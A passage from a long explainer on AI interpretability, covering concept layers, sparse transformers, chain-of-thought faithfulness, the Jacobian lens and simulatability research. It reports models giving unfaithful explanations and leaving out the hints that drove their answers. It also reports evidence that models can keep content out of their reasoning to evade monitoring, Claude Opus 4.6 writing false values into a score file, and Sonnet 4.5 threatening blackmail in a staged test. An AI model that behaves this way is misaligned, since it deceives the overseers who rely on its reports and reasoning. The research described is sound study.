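The explanation is a short list of concepts, each with its contribution to the prediction. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, largely because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the diagnosis.

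According to MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, the method allows only five concepts per prediction. In the paper, five is an average, and it counts the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. If the contributions have sizes 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the first three cover 95%. With that average held at five, accuracy was as follows:

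| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | General photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| MIT method | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Best rival concept method tested | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |

De Santis and colleagues also tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. An earlier method still matched the original network on birds while using just one or two random words per prediction. That method had marked each concept only on photographs of the species it was supposed to describe, and a concept marked on only one species is another name for that species. With the MIT method, real concepts beat random words when predictions used three to five concepts on average, but not when they used ten or more. Even with few concepts, random words did far better than chance, so some leakage remains.

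The whole prediction is computed from the named concepts, but these carry information that their names don't describe. Nobody can read the step from pixels to concepts, and De Santis and colleagues accept that there is no systematic way to check whether the network detects a concept as intended. The explanation also applies to the converted model, not the original. The converted model is less accurate, so the two must disagree on some images, and its concepts are only a rough guide to how the original makes predictions.

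### Transformers with most connections removed

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the earlier steps readable as well, by removing most of a network's connections. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so training can easily spread one concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

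The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could perform the task to a fixed standard with every other part held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, each a neuron or a single channel that carries one number, and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

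1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits could do the tasks with everything else ablated, and that the models did badly when only the circuits were ablated. A circuit for closing Python lists also let the researchers predict mistakes. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. To recognise this, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for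 an ordinary list with one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for simple ones. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list made the sparse model mistake the list for a nested one.

These circuits consist of the model's own weights, so they avoid the error nodes that limit attribution graphs. But each circuit covers one narrow task, and its parts also do other work. The quotation circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The list-closing circuit is messier, with 283 connections for its components and another 1,217 for the parts that the researchers left out of their description. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely, which included removing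 some unnecessary parts by hand. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. The researchers also acknowledge that ablating to the average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary transformers. This result is encouraging because it doesn't depend on choosing a task first.

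The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Increasing sparsity also makes a model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect this approach to produce a frontier model, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

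Researchers have also begun using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in corresponding ways, but the researchers call the results preliminary.

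### A language model built for attribution

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, put a concept layer into a much larger model, Steerling-8B. It has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens before learning to follow instructions. They designed it around a definition of faithful attribution that applies to a particular model, a particular set of interventions and a chosen tolerance. An attribution has to meet two conditions:

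- *Agreement*: the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, so that |actual change − predicted change| is no greater than the tolerance.
- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for these interventions.

If a concept called "cooking" contributes 1.2 to the logit for "oven", agreement requires that removing the concept lower the logit by about 1.2. A plain gradient can violate agreement, and an unfamiliar baseline, such as a black photograph, can violate validity.

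This definition lets researchers test faithfulness, but only for the interventions they list. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if it meets three further conditions: the scored variables are part of the computation, their names describe them accurately, and together they account for a stated share of the prediction. They say that meeting these conditions doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable.

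The researchers had to define the concepts before training the model. They used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts, and trained a smaller model to mark these concepts throughout the training text. When people saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept, they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. People rated the automatically generated names about as highly as names that other people had written.

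Steerling-8B splits the list of numbers at the end of its transformer into three parts, and each token's logit splits in the same way:

logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns about three unnamed concepts for every named one, to represent what the named ones miss. Extra training terms reward it for detecting the right named concepts and penalise unnamed concepts that duplicate them. Training also randomly switches off the remainder, which neither kind of concept captures, to stop the model from relying on it. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token. A user can select a passage of output and see which concepts contributed most, which words of the prompt mattered, and which passages in the training data are similar. The similar passages did not necessarily cause the output.

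### How much of the prediction the concepts carry

The output splits exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder, but this split can still explain little. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89.3% of the output after instruction training. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much people can read. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, even though they cancel out and the logit equals the remainder. Removing the remainder would raise the share to 100%, but the researchers kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

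Leakage affects this model too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its score could correctly predict the effect of removing it, even though its name would leave out gender. Their measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. The concept layer also makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. Nearly all the rest belong to a transformer that determines which concepts are active, and the concept scores don't show how it does this.

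Attribution to the prompt's words is less well justified. Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients, with the mask symbol as the baseline. Masking a whole word meets the validity condition, but integrated gradients also uses blends of the word and the mask, which never occur in training. Agreement can also fail when an output requires two words together, as in the AND rule for fraud. Each word then scores 0.5, but masking either one lowers the output by 1.

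An early version of the model showed why validity matters for concepts. When the researchers tried to steer its writing by adding a concept's direction to earlier layers, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how much of the direction they added. The model's training had not included such changes. Steering improved after the researchers added them to the training.

### Performance against ordinary models

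Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, both before and after instruction training:

| Model | Average on seven tests, before | Average on six tests, after |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

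Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Afterwards it scored 26% below. Not all of this gap is due to making the model interpretable. Madsen and colleagues attribute some early weaknesses to a lack of mathematics and code in the training text and to a schedule that masked too many words, problems they only partly corrected later.

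They made a cleaner comparison with their smaller models, which they trained with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by the same small amount at every scale. The evidence for that is limited, because the smallest models had the same library of concepts as the largest. In a model with 10 million parameters, the concept layer would take up about 89% of them. This handicap shrinks as models grow, which makes the interpretable models appear to improve faster than they otherwise would.

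Steerling-8B is still far behind the leading models. Training it took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, less than any model in the table, and those models are small by current standards. Before instruction training, it solved 8.5% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that leading commercial models had largely mastered by 2024.

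## Explanations in words, from the model or from its activations

The easiest way to get an explanation for a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. This takes no special tools, and the explanation comes in ordinary sentences instead of a diagram of neurons. But the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

### Why the reply is another prediction

A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting one token at a time. If a user asks "Why did you choose B?", the model runs on the whole conversation, including its earlier answer, and predicts text that would fit. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that this is a separate computation and is not guaranteed to use whatever drove the answer. Attention lets the model draw on its activations from earlier in the conversation, but the model could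 also construct a plausible reason from the question and answer alone, as a stranger reading the conversation could.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59 differed from the computation they traced. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close enough to 92. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

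Schools teach this method of carrying the 1, and the training text contains many descriptions of it. Haiku learned to describe addition from those descriptions, but it learned to add by being trained to get totals right, and training didn't require its description to match how it adds. The rival account, in which language models add using a kind of trigonometry, doesn't involve carrying a 1 either.

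### Hints that go unmentioned

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a more plausible explanation of the answer than one given afterwards, because the model takes its earlier steps as input when it produces the answer. Researchers test whether the text is faithful by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

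Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40 cases, the model scores 25%.

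Anthropic ran this test on two models in April 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

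A low score doesn't mean that the written steps had no effect. In July 2026, as Exame also reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can affect the steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what influenced the answer from the steps the model took to reach it. A text can describe those steps correctly without mentioning the influence.

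A model's written explanation can also misstate how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round the result down, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote a value for the cosine, multiplied it by five and arrived at 4. The attribution graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards from the hint to find a cosine value that would produce 4, although the text read like an ordinary calculation.

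Such text can mislead another model as well as a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had GPT-6.2 Astra look for rule-breaking in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase, so this single result shouldn't be treated as a general rate. We would expect such an increase if the reasoning supplied plausible justifications for actions that looked suspicious without them.

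### When a model needs its written steps

The case for chain of thought as an explanation rests on a transformer's fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it has to produce a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there. If a calculation has 30 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the model can manage five steps per token, it has to write down at least five intermediate results before the answer. The text is then part of the computation, and someone who reads it is reading some of the steps that produced the answer.

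*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument and says that thinking out loud raises the share of the relevant computation that happens in language. It describes the reasoning of older models that think step by step only when prompted as less trustworthy, because that text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output. Researchers can test whether a model depends on its text by editing the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

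The argument also explains why models can leave out hints so easily. Choosing the option that a hint names takes very little computation, so the model doesn't need to write anything about it. The hint experiments are therefore good evidence about whether models disclose simple influences, but much weaker evidence about whether the steps of a long calculation are real. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs. Even so, a model may need to write out a calculation without needing to write down why it aimed for a particular result.

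Models also need written working for fewer problems than they used to, and when they leave it out, the text of the answer doesn't explain how they reached it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives figures from the report in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes.

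AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. This shows what models can do when told to, but AISI has no figures on how often they do it unprompted.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models are better at reasoning without written steps if they were better at predicting text after their initial training, and that some changes to a model's architecture also help. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how much the text reveals.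 Developers want models that predict text well, so improvement in reasoning without written steps will be hard to avoid. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two improve together and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. If so, it can take more steps before it has to write anything down.

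### The Jacobian lens: a list of words for each activation

If a model doesn't write its steps down, researchers have to look for them in its activations. In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that turns an activation into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it in detail.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It records how much each number in one list changes when someone slightly increases each number in another. Here the first list is the residual stream at the end of the network, and the second is the residual stream partway through. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

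J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the list at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is the final list at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 samples of text. To read an activation h, they calculate

word scores = softmax( W × norm( J(ℓ) × h ) )

where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final list into token scores, norm is the usual rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one. In effect, the researchers replace all the remaining layers with one table and see which words come out.

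Averaging lets the lens do more than forecast the next word. Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer yes if the animal is a spider". A direction that represents spiders would push the model towards "yes" here, but in other prompts it might push towards "eight" or "web". These effects depend on the question and largely cancel out over 1,000 samples. The direction's tendency to make the word "spider" more likely, either next or later in the text, should remain. The lens therefore picks out concepts that the model is in a position to put into words, even if it never does.

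An earlier, simpler version, the logit lens, applies W directly to the activation. It works well in the last layers but gives mostly meaningless words in earlier ones, because a concept's direction changes from layer to layer and the logit lens, unlike J(ℓ), doesn't correct for that.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers. The word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lists about 70% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

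The lists can also show calculations unrelated to the text the model is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the list, followed some layers later by "seven". In the last few layers, the list showed only the rest of the word.

### Swapping one word for another

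A word might appear in the list even if the model doesn't use it to compute the answer. To test this, the researchers measured how strongly an activation pointed in the "spider" direction and in the "ant" direction, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 then answered "6". On 50 two-step questions of this kind, a swap with a randomly chosen alternative produced the wrong answer that matched the alternative 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

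Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, "8", by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer, so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The same swap can change the answers to different questions. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected. Countries were the easiest to swap, and number words were among the hardest.

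The paper calls the part of an activation that a small number of these word directions can reproduce the J-space. It typically allows up to 25 directions at a time. The researchers found the direction for each concept by a method that didn't use the lens, split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped each part separately. They did this for two tasks. In the first, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the second, it answered two-step questions:

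| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest replies | New answer became the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The part of the concept inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The rest of the concept had a 28% success rate in the second task, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

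The researchers also removed the most active contents of the J-space at every point in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model still wrote fluently, judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller model.

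These results help explain why self-explanations can be right about some things and wrong about others. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Its answer about the language came from the J-space, while its choice of Spanish words came from somewhere else. A user who asked about the language would have got a wrong account of what the model was doing, even though the answer matched the contents of the J-space.

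### What the word lists leave out

The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "spider". Many ideas need several words, and the researchers have only begun to extend the method to those. Its lists from the first third of the network are mostly noise. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance in the activations at any layer, so most of what the network computes doesn't appear in it.

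Identifiability is a problem here too. There are more word directions than numbers in an activation, so many different mixtures of words add up to the same activation. The researchers get a usable answer by allowing only a few words in the mixture, but they describe their limit as somewhat arbitrary.

Even a perfect list would give the results of the model's steps but not how the model carried them out. The lens showed that Opus 4.5 reached 21 on its way to 49, but not how it added 4 and 17. To learn how, a researcher would need something like the attribution graph that showed Haiku's two paths.

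Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. One, an interpretability researcher, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 samples of text. The researcher also considered a simpler explanation of the two-step results, in which "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness and the model never takes a separate step through the country. The difference in depth between swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer counts against this explanation, but on some of the Qwen prompts the two swaps worked about equally well.

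The reviewer concluded that the paper gives strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the lens is a useful but rough way to read it. We should expect the lens to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. The reviewer considers it better for suggesting why a model did something than for confirming it.

During a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the list of words read from its activations. This suggests that the model represented what it was doing as deceptive, but the word might only describe the scene and have played no part in the decision. Another experiment removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5's activations while it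 read a staged story that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. The model then sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had never done before. Anthropic suggests that the model's earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. The reviewer pointed out that removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, which could by itself change its later behaviour.

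### Whole sentences from an activation

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, aren't limited to single words. They work like sparse autoencoders, except that the middle stage is a piece of text. Two language models take part:

1. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
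3. Training compares the rebuilt activation with the original and rewards descriptions that make the two more alike.

People don't have to supply correct descriptions, which is useful because nobody knows them. If the second model can rebuild the activation accurately from the text, the text must contain much of the activation's information.

But the description doesn't have to be true. Suppose the activation comes from a sentence about Dallas and the description refers to "a news report about Houston". The second model could still reconstruct whatever part of the activation the two Texan cities share, so naming the wrong city would make the reconstruction only slightly worse. The news report might also be invented, without making it any worse. Real descriptions do contain such false statements. Researchers can check a claim about the input text against the text itself, but they can't do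 the same for a claim about what the model intended, and the description is worded just as confidently in both cases.

The first model is also a capable language model that can make its own inferences. If an activation represents an angry customer and a refund, it may add that the model being described plans to apologise, because that is what usually happens next. Its description can therefore fill gaps with plausible guesses, just as a self-explanation can.

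The reviewer of the lens paper drew on Anthropic's tests with an automated auditor, a program that investigates another model's behaviour, to compare the lens with the autoencoders. The lens was about as useful as the autoencoders in some settings and takes much less compute to train and run. It did far worse at explaining why a model had switched languages or exploited a flaw in its scoring, perhaps because such explanations are hard to express in one token. The reviewer was not sure that the tests' reference answers were correct, since they depended partly on the autoencoders.

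### What would show that a self-explanation is true

If a hint changes a model's answer but the model's explanation doesn't mention the hint, readers can't tell from the explanation whether the computation that produced it used the hint. Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the internal computations of four small open models to see whether the cause of an answer had any effect on the computation that produced the explanation.

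Each question came after a sentence that endorsed a wrong option, X: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." Across 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three of the four models. The models then had to complete the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In three of the models, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert; in the other, 6.4% did.

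Eftekharizadeh tested three kinds of evidence that researchers often accept as proof that a model uses particular information. Each looked promising until it was compared with a suitable control.

The first was to find a few components that account for most of the sentence's effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, the best components had 2.4 times as much effect as random ones of the same kind. On another set, the ratio fell below the threshold of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set beforehand, and the effect was too weak to measure reliably. Components can also rank highly because they help with writing in general.

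The second was to copy activations from the run that answered the question into the run that explained the answer. This changed the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194. But activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said. Activations from almost any other run would have had some effect.

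The third was to find a direction in the activations that represents which option the expert named. In Llama-3.2-3B, such a direction accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation on questions it hadn't been fitted to. Removing it shifted the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.28% of the shift that comes from actually changing the expert's choice. This was small but clearly different from zero, and it beat a random direction of a similar shape. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction in the same way after scrambling the record of which option the expert had named. The scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The quantity that matters is

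specificity = effect of the real direction − effect of the scrambled direction

and it was too small to meet the standard, which required the scrambled direction to produce reliably less than half the effect. Information can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations without any good evidence that the model uses it.

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass one version of the third test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value instead of removing it. However, the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did, which might explain its larger effect. The experiments also changed two things at once, because when the expert named a different option, the expert also stopped agreeing with the answer that the model had to explain.

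The models may still have used the expert's opinion when writing their explanations, in a form that these tests couldn't detect. Eftekharizadeh claims only that the evidence doesn't establish that they did. The tests do indicate fairly precisely what better evidence would require. The researcher would have to know the cause of the answer, change how the model represents that cause while it writes the explanation, and find that the explanation changes to match. A control that alters the activations by the same amount, but without the relevant information, would need to have much less effect. The explanation would also have to name the cause, since a model could use the expert's opinion throughout and never mention it.

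Anthropic's experiment with sports meets more of these conditions than most. When the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, the model named rugby, and changes of equal size outside the J-space rarely had this effect. But the model was reporting a sport represented in its activations at that moment. Explaining an earlier answer is harder, because the model has to report what caused the answer and not just what it currently represents. To show that a model can do this, someone would have to swap the expert's opinion in the same way and find that the model's stated reason changed with it.

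## Whether designers can predict what a model will output

The bank's staff can tell from their linear model's formula how one more missed payment will affect any applicant. Nobody can read a large language model this way, so forecasting its output takes other methods, which depend on what someone wants to forecast. Before releasing a chatbot, the bank's staff might want to predict whether it will give the same answer when a customer repeats a question, what share of questions it will answer correctly, how it will answer a particular question that nobody has tried, or which questions it will get wrong. A developer can succeed at one of these predictions and fail at the others.

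### Running the same input twice

A trained network is a fixed formula, so running it twice on the same input should give the same output. But language models often give different answers to the same prompt, mostly because their developers want them to. The software around the network picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the network gives. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer should never change.

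In practice, the same prompt can still produce different outputs at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that an open Qwen model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

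The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and so does adding another 4. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server that handles many requests together may split up its sums differently depending on how many there are, so the answer one customer gets can depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers made the server add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 texts were identical. This method is slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

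Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but one different token can change everything that follows. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the top two tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. They ran a small reasoning model on competition mathematics at temperature 0, using 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Across these combinations, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. More precise arithmetic removed the variation on that test.

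*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition of a model's output a tractable engineering problem, and the evidence supports this. Repetition helps with investigating an answer afterwards, but the bank can't use it to predict how its chatbot will answer a new question.

### Forecasting an average

Developers can forecast a model's average performance without understanding how it works. As they use more computation to train language models, the average error in predicting text tends to fall along a smooth curve, such as

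error = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computation, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α (alpha) are constants. Developers fit the constants to small models and then extend the curve to a large one they haven't trained yet.

The curve can't forecast single answers because it contains no information about them. Suppose the bank uses it to predict, correctly, that its chatbot will get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The same forecast would be just as accurate for a second chatbot that also scored 80 but missed completely different questions, even though the two would give opposite answers to 40 of the 100.

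### Explanations as an aid to prediction

People need to know something about how a model decides to predict its answer to a new question without running it. They should be able to learn this from a good explanation. Researchers can therefore test explanations by measuring simulatability, which is how well people can work out a model's output, even when nobody knows the model's true reasoning.

In a typical experiment, people see a question, the model's answer and a second, related question. They guess how the model will answer the second question, then guess again after reading an explanation of the first answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two guesses as

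guess without explanation = P(x, y, x′)

guess with explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

where P is the person or program guessing, x is the first question, y is the model's answer to it, e is the explanation and x′ is the second question. The task is to say what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong.

If people guess a model's output correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 78% with one, the explanation improves their accuracy by 8 percentage points. Their accuracy could have risen by at most 30 points, so this is 8/30, or 27%, of the possible improvement.

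This gain is misleading if the explanations reveal the model's answer, which happens easily when people have to guess the output for the same input that the explanation is about. "The warm tone makes this a positive review" reveals the answer whether or not the tone affected it. Suppose 20 out of 100 explanations do this. Without explanations, people guess 14 of those 20 outputs correctly and 56 of the other 80. With explanations, they copy all 20 answers and guess 58 of the other 80 correctly. The total rises from 70 to 78, but six of the eight additional correct answers come from copying. For explanations that don't state the answer, the gain is only 2.5 percentage points. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by scoring the two groups separately or by asking about a different input.

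### What happens when people try it

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran some of the best-known early experiments, in which people guessed the prices a linear model would predict for New York apartments. People guessed more accurately when they could see the weights of a model with only two variables. But seeing the weights made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

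In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared several explanation methods by asking people to predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing explanations. LIME helped with tables of data, but most methods had no clear benefit. People's ratings of the explanations didn't show which ones had helped them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues later applied this kind of test to language models under the name counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Chen and colleagues found that convincing explanations did not give readers more accurate expectations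 than other explanations did.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's own explanations raised their accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations helped by stating a rule that also applied to the question they were predicting. Others included a persuasive but irrelevant detail that led people to abandon a correct guess.

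Language models that did the same task gained far more from explanations, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. But on the questions that people also answered, a language model's guess matched the human guess only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using models to do the predicting is cheap, but it is a poor substitute for testing people.

Such tests are rare. In a 2025 study for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database. They read the 253 that mentioned some kind of human evaluation and found that only 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a test of the method on people. Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* gives 126 instead of 128 and quotes the researchers as having expected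 30% to 40%.

The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and would have missed tests described only in the body of a paper. But even if it found only a tenth of the tests, the share would be 7%. Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't say how many people took part, and some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

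### When other models do the predicting

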